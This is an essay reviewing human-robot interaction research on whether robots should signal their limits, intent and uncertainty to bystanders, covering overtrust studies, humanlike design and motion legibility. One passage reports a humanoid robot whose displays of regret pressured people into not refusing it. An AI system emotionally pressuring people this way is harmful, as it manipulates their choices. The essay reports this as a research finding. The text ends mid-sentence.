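# Should physical robots signal their limitations and uncertainty to the people around them?

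## What could a robot tell the people around it, and why might they need to know?

Robots now share streets, shops and stations with people who have no part in running them. Researchers in human-robot interaction study what a robot should signal to these people, such as where it is heading, what it cannot do, and when its software is unsure what its sensors have detected. Researchers disagree about how much of this information bystanders need.

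Suppose a hospital visitor leading a toddler by the hand meets a humanoid robot carrying a crate. The crate blocks the camera that covers the floor, so the robot cannot detect anything below knee height. The robot has two lenses where a person's eyes would be, so the visitor assumes it can look down. The visitor cannot tell from its appearance that this is wrong. The robot's software may even report a clear path, because a child outside the camera's view does not appear in the data.

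### Five messages, three audiences

The robot could give the visitor several kinds of information. It could show that no human is steering it. An *intent signal* shows what the robot will do next, such as pass on the left. A *limitation signal* shows what it cannot do or sense, in this case low obstacles. An *uncertainty signal* shows how unsure the robot is at that moment about what it perceives or should do, for example when its software cannot tell whether the visitor is about to step aside. The robot could also ask for help, for example with a trolley that blocks its way.

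Some of this information stays true for years and some for less than a second. A printed label could cover a permanent limitation, but some limitations come and go with the load, as in the crate example. Intent and uncertainty need signals that update in real time. These can be implicit in the robot's ordinary motion, such as slowing down or swerving early, or explicit, using added lights, text, sound or speech.

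One experiment suggests that stating limitations and stating intentions have different effects. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), people saw interactions in which a robot stated its limitations, its intentions, both or neither. Stated limitations made the situation much less ambiguous to viewers, with a mean rating of 1.87 against 3.52 for control statements. Stated intentions made no overall difference, and on their own they left viewers slightly more confused than control statements did (3.72 against 3.32). The study was about people assisting a robot, who benefit from knowing why it is having trouble. Someone deciding which way to step in a corridor may well need to know the robot's intentions instead.

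The people around a robot differ in how much they know about it. An operator runs or supervises the robot, has training, and usually has a screen. A user chose the robot's service, can read the instructions, and learns from repeated use. A *bystander* is a person near the robot who neither operates it nor chose to use it, and who has had no training with it. Researchers also call such people "incidentally copresent persons", and *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) points out that they meet the robot with no prior intention or expectation. A manufacturer has no way to reach them beforehand, so they can learn about the robot only from the robot or the setting, in the few seconds before they pass it. The wording also has to suit the audience. "Floor camera blocked" helps an operator, but a bystander needs to hear that children should keep clear of the robot's feet.

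Bystanders also have no obligation to pay attention to a robot. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how passers-by responded to a robot the size of a sidewalk delivery robot in public places over nine days. In this Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controlled the robot, which looked autonomous. The team staged moments when the robot got stuck at an ambiguous obstacle, such as a puddle with leaves in it. A pair of lenses on its body then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help. In the first days, most passers-by walked on without paying much attention. The team added a flagpole that waved and pointed, saw no significant increase in attention, and then tried a two-note beep.

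People respond to a robot even when they ignore its messages. *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026) describes an ethnographic study by Pelikan and colleagues in which bystanders stepped aside for street robots, adjusted their pace or briefly gave up priority. Each adjustment depends on a guess about what the robot can do and is about to do.

### Trust, reliance and how well they fit the robot

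The standard vocabulary for such guesses comes from research on autopilots and factory control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that someone or something will help her achieve her aims when she is vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what people do in response to a robot's actions or advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because time pressure, workload and effort also matter. A visitor who is late may squeeze past a robot she does not trust, so watching where she walks measures her reliance better than a questionnaire about trust does.

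*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) treats trustworthiness as a property of the robot, defined as the extent to which its body, behaviour and cues support appropriate reliance. The paper explicitly includes bystanders as well as users. This stretches Lee and See's older definition a little, because they hold that trust arises only where a person depends on the machine for some goal of her own. The visitor has such a goal even though she isn't using the humanoid, since she wants to get down the corridor unhurt and depends on the robot not to injure her.

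Lee and See then distinguish three aspects of how trust relates to what a machine can do. *Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's capabilities. *Resolution* is how finely that trust varies with the level of capability. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function (functional specificity) or moment (temporal specificity), rather than to the machine as a whole over the long run.

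An example shows why one word is not enough. A robot grasps 90% of light objects and 60% of heavy ones. Half the objects it meets are light, so it succeeds 75% of the time. The example uses the success rate a person expects as a measure of her trust.

- Ana expects 75% on everything. She is right about the robot as a whole, yet she trusts it 15 points too much with every heavy object and 15 points too little with every light one. Her trust lacks functional specificity. If four objects in five turn out to be heavy, the true average drops to 66% and even her overall figure is wrong, although nothing about the robot has changed.
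- Ben expects 78% on light objects and 72% on heavy ones. He has noticed a difference, but a fall of 30 points in ability moves his trust by only 6. That is poor resolution.
- Carla expects 98% and 68%. Her resolution is perfect, and her calibration is off by 8 points in both cases.

Suppose the lights dim for an hour and the robot can grasp only 40% of heavy objects during that time. Anyone who still expects 60% lacks temporal specificity. A limitation signal ("weak with heavy loads") would help Ana, and an uncertainty signal that responds to the dim light would help everyone. An intent signal would not correct anyone's estimate of these success rates, but it would show which rate applies to the robot's next action.

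Bystanders are poorly placed to judge how much to trust a robot. According to Lee and See, initial trust comes from experience of similar situations and even from gossip. They also say that a person's general readiness to trust has the most influence while the situation is ambiguous, and less as the relationship goes on. A bystander's encounter with a robot is usually too short for that influence to fade.

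*Overtrust* is trust that exceeds the robot's real abilities; *undertrust*, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. Wagner and colleagues tie overtrust more closely to risk. In their definition, cited in *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021), a person misjudges the risk because she underestimates the chance of a mistake, the loss it would cause, or both. Considering risk is useful for physical robots because the visitor might know that humanoids sometimes fall but not how much this one weighs with its crate, and so underestimate the harm a fall could do.

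The matching terms for behaviour are older. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* for overreliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions, and *disuse* for neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Both terms describe people who use the machine, so they have to be adapted for bystanders. A bystander's version of misuse is standing within reach of a robot arm in the belief that it will stop, and the nearest thing to disuse is stepping off the pavement into traffic to avoid a harmless delivery robot.

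Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which are common when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. A robot's uncertainty signals can have the same problem. Suppose a robot gets into difficulty in 10 of every 1,000 encounters, and its warning light comes on in 9 of those 10 but also in a tenth of the 990 harmless ones. The light comes on 108 times, and 99 of those are false alarms, so people who see it every day will learn to ignore it.

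### Uncertainty, vagueness and ambiguity

Roboticists have used "uncertain" loosely, sometimes as a synonym for "ambiguous". *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate definitions for the three terms in its title. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, as when someone tells a robot to fetch the toy car from under the table and the robot can't see the car. An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings, as "pick up the apple" does when there are several apples. A concept is vague if it has no sharp boundary, like "thoroughly" in "clean this table thoroughly".

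They further divide uncertainty into *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what the robot lacks in knowledge or ability, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of its surroundings, such as people who move unpredictably. The two kinds call for different responses. A robot that cannot see the toy car can move and look again. Looking again won't settle where a running child will be in two seconds, so the sensible response is to leave more room or slow down.

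Sun and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, ambiguity and vagueness in how a robot interprets its user's instructions. Bystanders give no instructions, but the distinctions still apply. The humanoid in the corridor may be uncertain whether a dark patch is a bag or a shadow. A raised hand is ambiguous because it could be a greeting or a request to stop. The instruction to "keep a polite distance" is vague in any building.

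A robot's own signal can also be ambiguous. Pagliarani and colleagues note that hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure, and an onlooker cannot tell which. Yu and colleagues describe a delivery robot that paused at police tape in September 2022 and then drove under it into a crime scene, confusing the people watching. The pause may well have been a sign of uncertainty, but onlookers could not tell from it what the robot was unsure about or what it would do next.

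### The robots that people now meet

Bystanders already meet driverless cars in large numbers. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran its service in 14 cities by September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, about 51,000 a day. Nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, so a pedestrian at a crossing will often face a car with nobody inside to make eye contact with. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) invited anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to download the app and hail a ride, but people crossing the road can encounter these cars without having downloaded it.

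Other robots are spreading less visibly. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics robots made up 47% of them, and many of those will rarely meet a member of the public. Hospitality robots, which include guides and information points in public places, came second. Full-size humanoids are still few, at about 7,000 units, and most of their current uses are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. This complicates even the simplest of the five messages, because a humanoid at a trade fair may be operating automatically one moment and under a person's control the next.

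In June 2026, the Asia Business Daily reported that a humanoid robot's spinning kick had hit a kindergarten boy in the abdomen when he leaned in close during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang (Lim, 2026, *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*). Local media identified the robot as a Unitree G1, and the boy was reportedly not seriously hurt. Lim adds that robots of this type can perform complex programmed moves but are still weak at recognising sudden changes around them. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot had functioned "as intended". If so, there was no malfunction to detect and no reason for an uncertainty signal to come on. The crowd did not know that a robot able to do a spinning kick might not register a child.

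### Three answers

In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) come close to arguing that a robot should signal everything relevant. They call for transparency at all levels of a robot's functioning, from the way it generates movement to its internal states, so that people's trust rests on an understanding of what it does. They also note that overly transparent systems can overwhelm people and that explanations should vary with the person who receives them. A robot can adapt to a user it meets every day, but it has almost no information about a stranger in a corridor, who may have only about two seconds to spare.

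A narrower answer is that the robot should signal only its intent. A bystander can do little except wait, walk on or move aside, and that choice depends on what the robot does next. The robot can convey much of its intent through motion alone if the motion is *legible*, meaning that an observer can quickly infer the robot's goal from it. Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to communicate mainly through motion, with added cues only to clarify what remains ambiguous, but they also want people to come away with an accurate idea of the robot's capabilities. Signaling intent alone would not be enough in the hospital corridor, where the humanoid could accurately signal that it will walk straight ahead without making the toddler any safer.

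The remaining answer is to make the robot safe enough to need no signal. This would protect people who are not looking, cannot read or are very young. A fence would have protected the boy in Xinjiang better than any light on the robot's chest. Soft surfaces, low inertia and joints that give way can make an impact less severe even when collision avoidance fails. But Pagliarani and colleagues note that active safety can fail for reasons including blocked sensors and wrong predictions of human movement, and they warn that even a soft-looking robot can hit hard if it moves fast. A robot that relies on avoidance alone may also stop so often that it is of little use. Some hazards also depend on what people do. If a robot's mode is unclear or its dangers are poorly communicated, people can end up in places where no design protects them.

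The harm from a missing signal depends on what strangers assume without it. If people keep a wary distance from any unfamiliar machine, a robot that doesn't signal its limits does modest harm, mostly by wasting space and time. But someone could be injured if people assume the robot is competent, as the visitor did when she saw the lenses.

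## Do people defer to robots, and does a humanlike body make it worse?

The clearest case of people assuming a robot is competent comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 people met a guide robot before researchers set off smoke and alarms. All 26 followed the robot's directions, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

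This looks like *deference*, which means setting aside one's own judgement to follow a robot's advice or instruction. *Compliance* is broader and means doing what a robot asks when one could refuse. A person can comply without having an opinion to set aside, for example by holding a door for a delivery robot. Experiments measure both, and a design feature that affects one may not affect the other.

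### A staged fire and a faulty house robot

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher was steering the robot. For some participants, it went into the wrong room first and drove in a circle twice. Then smoke filled the hallway. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

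Following the robot made some sense, since it pointed towards an exit and a guide robot might well have information about where the fire was. The result also doesn't prove that the earlier mistakes made no difference. If only 80% of people who had seen the mistakes were inclined to follow, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow about one time in 18.

The follow-up trials are stronger evidence that people defer to robots. In some of them, the robot stopped moving before the fire and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, yet people still followed its directions once the smoke appeared. In others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most of these participants did not leave the way they had come in, and some headed for the dark room even though furniture blocked it. However, the institute counts 42 volunteers in all, which leaves only 16 for all the follow-ups.

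*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) found something similar outside an emergency. Forty people came one at a time to a house near the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot assistant received them. The robot worked properly for some visitors, but for others it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. It then asked every visitor to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop using a password it supplied.

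Visitors who had met the faulty robot rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied about as often as the others. Compliance depended more on whether visitors could undo the act than on whether the robot worked. This is a clear example of the gap between trust and reliance that Lee and See described.

### Did people trust the robot or the experimenters?

Volunteers in a university study can reasonably assume that nobody will let them come to harm. They may follow a robot into a dark room because they trust the researchers who put it there. If so, these experiments measure trust in the researchers, and we can learn little from them about whether someone would defer to a robot in a hospital corridor.

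Salem's team addressed this objection in a second paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), which sorted the explanations that their 40 participants had given. Eight people (20%) mentioned the experiment, for instance saying that they thought it best to do as they were told. The team had not asked about this directly, so the true number may be higher. Another 26 people (65%) gave answers that the team labelled "autopilot", meaning that they had simply followed instructions. Some participants regarded the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer, so it is unclear whose instructions these 26 thought they were following. The objection therefore accounts for some of the compliance, but we can't tell how much from these data.

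A better test would use people who don't know they are in an experiment. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) did this at two Harvard dormitories with locked outer doors. The researchers parked a TurtleBot, a plain wheeled research robot, outside and had it ask passers-by in a synthetic voice to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers in, and an email that week had warned students about thieves who got in this way. The passers-by were bystanders who had no contact with the researchers until afterwards.

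Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let the robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. Across the whole study, 15 individuals or groups said the robot might be a bomb, and 13 of them helped it anyway.

People will therefore do risky things for a robot even when no experimenter is present. But most people who were alone refused the robot when it gave no reason, so compliance was far below 26 out of 26.

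Other people's behaviour can also outweigh the robot's directions. In 2019 Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, put 480 online participants through a simulated office evacuation with a 40-second countdown. Wagner had also worked on the staged fire. In some versions a single robot led the participant towards an exit, and in others a series of stationary robots pointed the way. Half the participants saw a crowd of animated figures running in the opposite direction, and half had earlier seen the robot take a roundabout route to a meeting room. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, gives the share who followed the robot in each case:

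| | No crowd, no earlier mistake | No crowd, earlier mistake | Crowd, no earlier mistake | Crowd, earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot leads the way | 75% | 60% | 45% | under 12% |
| Stationary robots point | 27% | 19% | 2% | 3% |

When stationary robots pointed one way and the crowd ran the other, nearly nine in ten participants went with the crowd. In this study, fewer participants also seem to have followed the robot that led the way if it had made a mistake earlier. An earlier mistake did not have this effect in the staged fire.

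An online countdown is less frightening than real smoke, so the simulation may understate how readily people follow a robot in a real fire. Wagner acknowledges that attempts to repeat simulated studies with physical robots have had mixed results, and he cites a physical experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. By 2023, when they published *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar and Wagner had taken nearly 70 people through a physical evacuation with a surprise smoke alarm, and they planned to add actors who ignore the robot. Until such results are available, the rate at which people followed the robot in the 2016 staged fire is best read as the top of a wide range, because participants had little time and no crowd to follow, and the robot carried a sign identifying it as a guide.

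People deferred even to robots without humanlike bodies. The robot in the staged fire was a mobile base with pointer arms, and the one at the dormitory had no limbs.

### What a humanlike shape adds

Testing whether a robot's shape affects deference requires keeping its advice the same while changing its body. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt, and it also measures deference in the strict sense, because each participant answers before the robot does. In each of 12 trials of a simulated drone task, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with one symbol for enemies or another for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again, then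 chose whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the team showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It agreed or disagreed at random, without processing the images. In the first experiment, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed and kept it in 98.8% of cases when the robot agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance, when the robot disagreed. In 61.9% of disagreements, their decisions about whether to kill also went against their first identification.

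These people never learned whether an answer was right, so they had no way to discover that the robot was guessing, and it would be wrong to call them gullible. Suppose a participant thinks that she is right 60% of the time and the robot 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, either she is right and the robot wrong (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12) or the reverse (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32). By these estimates, the robot is right in 73% of disagreements, so she should switch. Her reasoning is sound, but it relies on a badly wrong estimate of the robot's accuracy. A robot that is right 80% of the time could truthfully say "I can make mistakes", so hearing this does little to correct her estimate.

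The confidence ratings are consistent with this. Participants who kept their answer began with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched. Those who switched were no more confident afterwards, so they went along with the robot while still unsure that it was right.

The first experiment had 135 participants. About half sat two metres from RoboThespian, a humanoid 1.75 metres tall with an animated face, and the rest saw a projection of the same robot at the same height. Physical presence made no difference to how often they deferred. By contrast, Holbrook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people were more willing to throw books in the trash when the robot asking them was in the room than when it was on a screen. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that their own robot may have been so humanlike in both versions that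 physical presence added little. Because both groups saw a humanoid, this comparison can't be used to tell whether a humanlike body affects deference.

The second experiment, run online with 423 people, did vary the robot's shape. One group worked with the animated humanoid. Another worked with a motionless machine with cameras, which spoke the same lines in the same voice. A third had the same machine, but after a spoken introduction it gave its answers only in a text box. Participants reversed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text-only machine.

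Holbrook and colleagues report a modest effect of humanlike design, and the difference between the humanoid and the text-only machine is statistically significant. But the talking machine, which had no face or limbs, had at least as large an effect as the humanoid. The extra three or four points therefore seem to come from responsive speech, and there was no detectable additional effect from the body.

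However, the experiment was a weak test of what a strongly humanlike body would do, because the humanoid's face and gestures, shown on a computer screen, hardly made it seem more human than the talking machine. On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, participants gave the humanoid 2.61, the talking machine 2.54 and the text-only machine 2.30.

Research on humanlike design in general makes its effects look more favorable. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) pooled 187 effect sizes from 78 studies and found a medium positive effect overall. But most of those studies measured how people perceived the robot, and there was no positive effect on task performance. Few of the pooled results bear on what people do when a robot gives bad advice.

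Studies of compliance mostly find that a robot's shape has little effect. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021), participants searched blurry radar images for military vehicles while a coach gave feedback and urged them to keep practising when they asked to stop. The coach was a woman, a Nao (a small humanoid robot) or a disguised Roomba vacuum cleaner. The Nao scores about 46 on a 100-point scale of humanlike appearance, and the Roomba scores less than 1. A second study, with participants from an organisation with a strict chain of command, added Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot.

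People kept going at a robot's request for up to 11 minutes, though they complied more with the human. The robots' humanlikeness had only a weak effect. If the human's influence came from her shape, people should have complied much more with the humanoid Nao than with the vacuum cleaner. But the first study had only ten people in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In a short review, *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) lists four papers that varied humanlikeness and found no significant influence on compliance. One of them, by Herzog and colleagues, was a virtual-reality study set in future public transport, which is close to a bystander's situation. But the review also lists a study by Agrawal and Williams in which people obeyed a robot security guard more often when they perceived it as more humanlike.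 That finding concerns perceived humanlikeness, which depends on more than the robot's shape.

Even when a robot's physical feature changes how people behave, it may not have the same effect as it does in a person. Taller people tend to get more compliance, but in *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025), the shorter robot got more. The study used a robotic service table with no humanlike features, in two heights, 95 and 132 centimetres. The researchers told 44 students that the experiment was over and left them waiting for their course credits. The table then rolled in with a tablet that invited them to answer 300 questions. Students who met the short table answered 132.9 questions on average, against 80.6 for the tall one. Those who met the short table also reported less discomfort.

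The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), and about the same number of students picked up the tablet in each group. Faber and colleagues suggest that people found the short table cute, or possibly childlike. If that is right, a robot can get people to comply by seeming harmless as well as by seeming powerful, and a large, imposing humanoid is not necessarily the most persuasive design.

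### Expressiveness and the cost of mistakes

A robot can make eye contact, nod, gesture and take turns in conversation without having a more humanlike body. There is better evidence that this humanlike behaviour increases deference than that a humanlike shape does. Haring and colleagues cite an experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues in which people followed a robot's suggestions more when it used gaze, gestures and physical closeness than when it used its voice alone.

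To see what happens when an expressive robot gets things wrong, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, compared two versions of Pepper, a humanoid robot made for social settings. Both had the same body and the same scripted lines, delivered by a hidden operator. One version made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while listening, and the other stayed still.

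In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with one of the two versions of the robot. In each of three rounds, they chatted with it and then made decisions. They picked the item they thought most useful for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for a different one. They also ranked five paintings and could revise the ranking after hearing the robot's critique. The robot spoke sensibly in the first two rounds, but in the third it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with bad logic, interrupted, and asked the men to repeat themselves.

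The errors cut the robot's influence over people's choices by more than half. Reported trust fell for both versions. This loss of trust affected the men's decisions when the robot was expressive, but trust and behaviour were only loosely connected when it was motionless. Activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds rose when the expressive robot made errors, but not when the motionless one made the same errors. The researchers infer that the men took the expressive robot's errors as a breach of manners and the motionless robot's errors as a glitch.

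This explanation fits both the engagement and the loss of trust. A nod or an "uh-huh" signals that a listener is following, so it encourages people to talk to the robot as they would to someone who understands them. An irrelevant answer then suggests that the nods meant nothing, which casts doubt on everything else the robot has said. A motionless robot has given no such signs of understanding, so people can treat its error as an isolated fault. In Lee and See's terms, expressiveness may lower the functional specificity of trust, because one kind of failure changes how much a person trusts the whole machine.

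The evidence for this is still limited. All the participants were men, and in the main experiment the faulty round always came last, when they may have been tired or bored. Further analyses in which the order varied gave only weak support for the pattern. The link from brain activity through the hormone oxytocin to lower trust comes from exploratory analysis. All the errors were conversational, and people may react differently to physical errors, such as a robot dropping a crate.

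Expressiveness can also soften the effect of a mistake. Robohub describes a test of BERT2, a humanoid assistant from the University of Bristol, which dropped an egg and displayed regret. Many people then hesitated to say no to it, apparently because they expected another show of distress. One complained of emotional blackmail, and another lied to the robot. Holbrook and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot that reacted with emotion to its own error seemed more trustworthy than a neutral robot that made no error. A display of regret may suggest that the robot has detected its mistake, whereas Pepper kept defending its bad logic.

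Topoglu's results seem to contradict the staged fire, where earlier mistakes did not reduce the number of people who followed the robot. The timing of the mistakes may explain the difference. Pepper made errors in the advice the men were judging, while the guide robot made its errors earlier, on the way to a meeting, and they had no obvious bearing on whether its directions in a fire were sound. The Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that people questioned the guide robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Nayyar and Wagner's simulations fit this explanation less well, because an earlier detour did seem to discourage people from following the robot.

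### Perceived intelligence and assigned role

Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often, in both experiments. In the second, participants on average rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of five). This fits the arithmetic of disagreement above, in which whether to switch answers depends on how good the robot seems. But participants gave these ratings after the task. Someone who has just switched her answer several times has a reason to describe the robot as intelligent, so the ratings may partly be a result of deferring.

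People did not rate the humanoid as significantly more intelligent than either machine, and all three scored about four out of five. A camera, a voice and confident answers were apparently enough to make a machine seem intelligent. Those who worry about humanoids in particular may be overlooking how competent other machines can seem.

The job a robot appears to have matters more in some experiments than anything about its body. At the Harvard dormitories, a cookie box, a logo and one extra sentence raised the share of lone passers-by who opened the door from 19% to 76%. Booth and colleagues also note that several people in the staged fire cited the robot's lit-up sign as a reason for their choice. Anyone can cheaply attach a sign to any robot.

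A role probably increases deference to a robot most when it gives people a reason to think the robot has relevant information or a right to be there, as a delivery does, and less when it merely places the robot above them. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a University of Toronto experiment in which 32 people worked with Pepper. They were more likely to trust its help when it assisted a human in authority than when it was the authority itself. The other results in McClurg's review are mixed. Sembroski and colleagues found that people complied more with a robot that seemed to outrank the experimenter. Hou and colleagues found that people followed whichever teammate had authority, human or robot.

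One of Wagner's principles for evacuation robots is that they should act as authority figures, because people often fail to leave a burning building. But people who obey such a robot would also follow it the wrong way if its map were out of date. For this reason, Wagner puts "do no harm" first among his principles, and says that nobody should deploy such a robot on the grounds that it is better than nothing.

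### When a body suggests abilities that the robot lacks

The robot's two lenses misled the visitor in the hospital corridor, even though the robot gave no advice and made no request. Researchers use the term *expectation discrepancy* for the gap between what a robot's body leads people to expect and what the robot can do. Haring and colleagues note that people tend to apply expectations from dealing with other humans to robots that were not designed to meet them.

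When people expect more from a robot than it can do, they can overtrust it at first and undertrust it later. Suppose people expect an expressive robot to handle 95% of situations and a plain one 80%, while both can really handle 70%. Before anything goes wrong, people overtrust the expressive robot by 25 points and the plain one by 10. Once the failures begin, the expressive robot disappoints people more, and their trust in it may drop below the level its real ability warrants. Ewart de Visser, one of Topoglu's co-authors, made the same point, saying that expressiveness "raises a bar the robot then fails to clear".

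Topoglu found that people withdraw their trust from an expressive robot after it makes errors. Regular users, who trust the robot at first and then see it fail, may therefore end up with a fair estimate of its abilities. This does little to protect a bystander, who usually passes the robot only once, before seeing it fail, and may be hurt by the first failure she sees.

The small effect of shape in the drone experiments may not carry over to her case either. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people trust a machine when its features seem to fit the task. A box with cameras looks as well suited to sorting images as a humanoid does, which would explain why a humanlike body had little effect. In a crowded corridor, though, a body with legs, hands and a face looks like one that can see its own feet, catch itself when it stumbles and stop for a child, so people may trust it more. This prediction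 is reasonable, but none of the experiments above tested it. RoboThespian was as tall as an adult, but people sat at a table and watched it talk. In evacuation research, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) still listed the effect of humanlike design on whether people follow a robot as a topic for future experiments.

The evidence does not establish that a humanlike body generally causes inappropriate deference. People do defer to robots that are wrong, sometimes most of the time, but they also do this with machines that have no face or limbs. Shape alone has shown little effect on behaviour, though the experiments were often small or took place on a screen. Responsive speech has a small effect. Expressive movement can make a robot more persuasive, but it can also make its errors more harmful. The robot's apparent competence and job seem to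 matter more, although the evidence on competence is largely correlational and a role that puts the robot in command can backfire.

The narrower claim is that a humanlike body leads strangers to assume a robot has humanlike senses and reflexes. This is more plausible and less tested. It matters more for bystanders, who rarely get advice from a robot but always have to guess what it can detect. Removing a robot's face would not make people cautious around it, and a plain machine with a confident voice and an official-looking sign may need to signal its limits as much as a humanoid does.

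## Can people tell from its movement what a robot is about to do?

A bystander may know nothing about a robot's sensors, but she can usually see it move and try to work out where it is going. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of movement that might help her. Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion matches what she would expect if she already knew the goal.

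A movement that makes a robot's intention clear may not be the movement people expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) illustrate this difference with handwriting in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. Most people can write very clearly if they make an effort, but a friend who opened their diary would expect the usual scrawl.

### A model of the observer

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to be efficient, meaning that it keeps some cost low, such as the length of its path. An observer who knows the goal expects the cheapest path to it, so a path with cost C gets a predictability score of exp(−C). An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason backwards. She has seen the robot move from its start S to its present position Q, and she asks how much sense that movement would make for each possible goal G. By Bayes' rule, and with an approximation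 that replaces all the possible paths by the cheapest one, this gives:

P(G | motion from S to Q) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point, so the exponent is the progress the robot has made towards G. P(G) is the prior, meaning how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved. Dividing by the total for all goals turns the results into probabilities. The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.

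Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for a cup at (1, 4), while another cup stands at (−1, 4). Both cups are 4.12 units from the start. The observer judges paths by their length and initially thinks both cups equally likely. Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 2), the hand is 2.06 units from the right-hand cup and 2.50 from the left-hand one. It has therefore made 2.06 units of progress towards the right-hand cup and 1.62 towards the other. The observer's probability that the hand is reaching for the right-hand cup is now exp(2.06) / (exp(2.06) + exp(1.62)), or about 0.61.

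Now suppose the hand swings out to the right and passes through (1.5, 2). It is 2.06 units from its goal, the right-hand cup, just as it was on the straight path. But it is 3.20 units from the left-hand cup, only 0.92 units closer than when it started. The probability that it is reaching for the right-hand cup rises to about 0.76. The detour helps the observer only because it would be an odd way to reach for the left-hand cup.

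The detour is 4.56 units long instead of 4.12, which lowers its predictability score by about a third. An observer who already knew the goal would wonder why the robot was taking a longer route.

To score a whole movement, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal over time, with more weight on the early part, when a hint is most useful:

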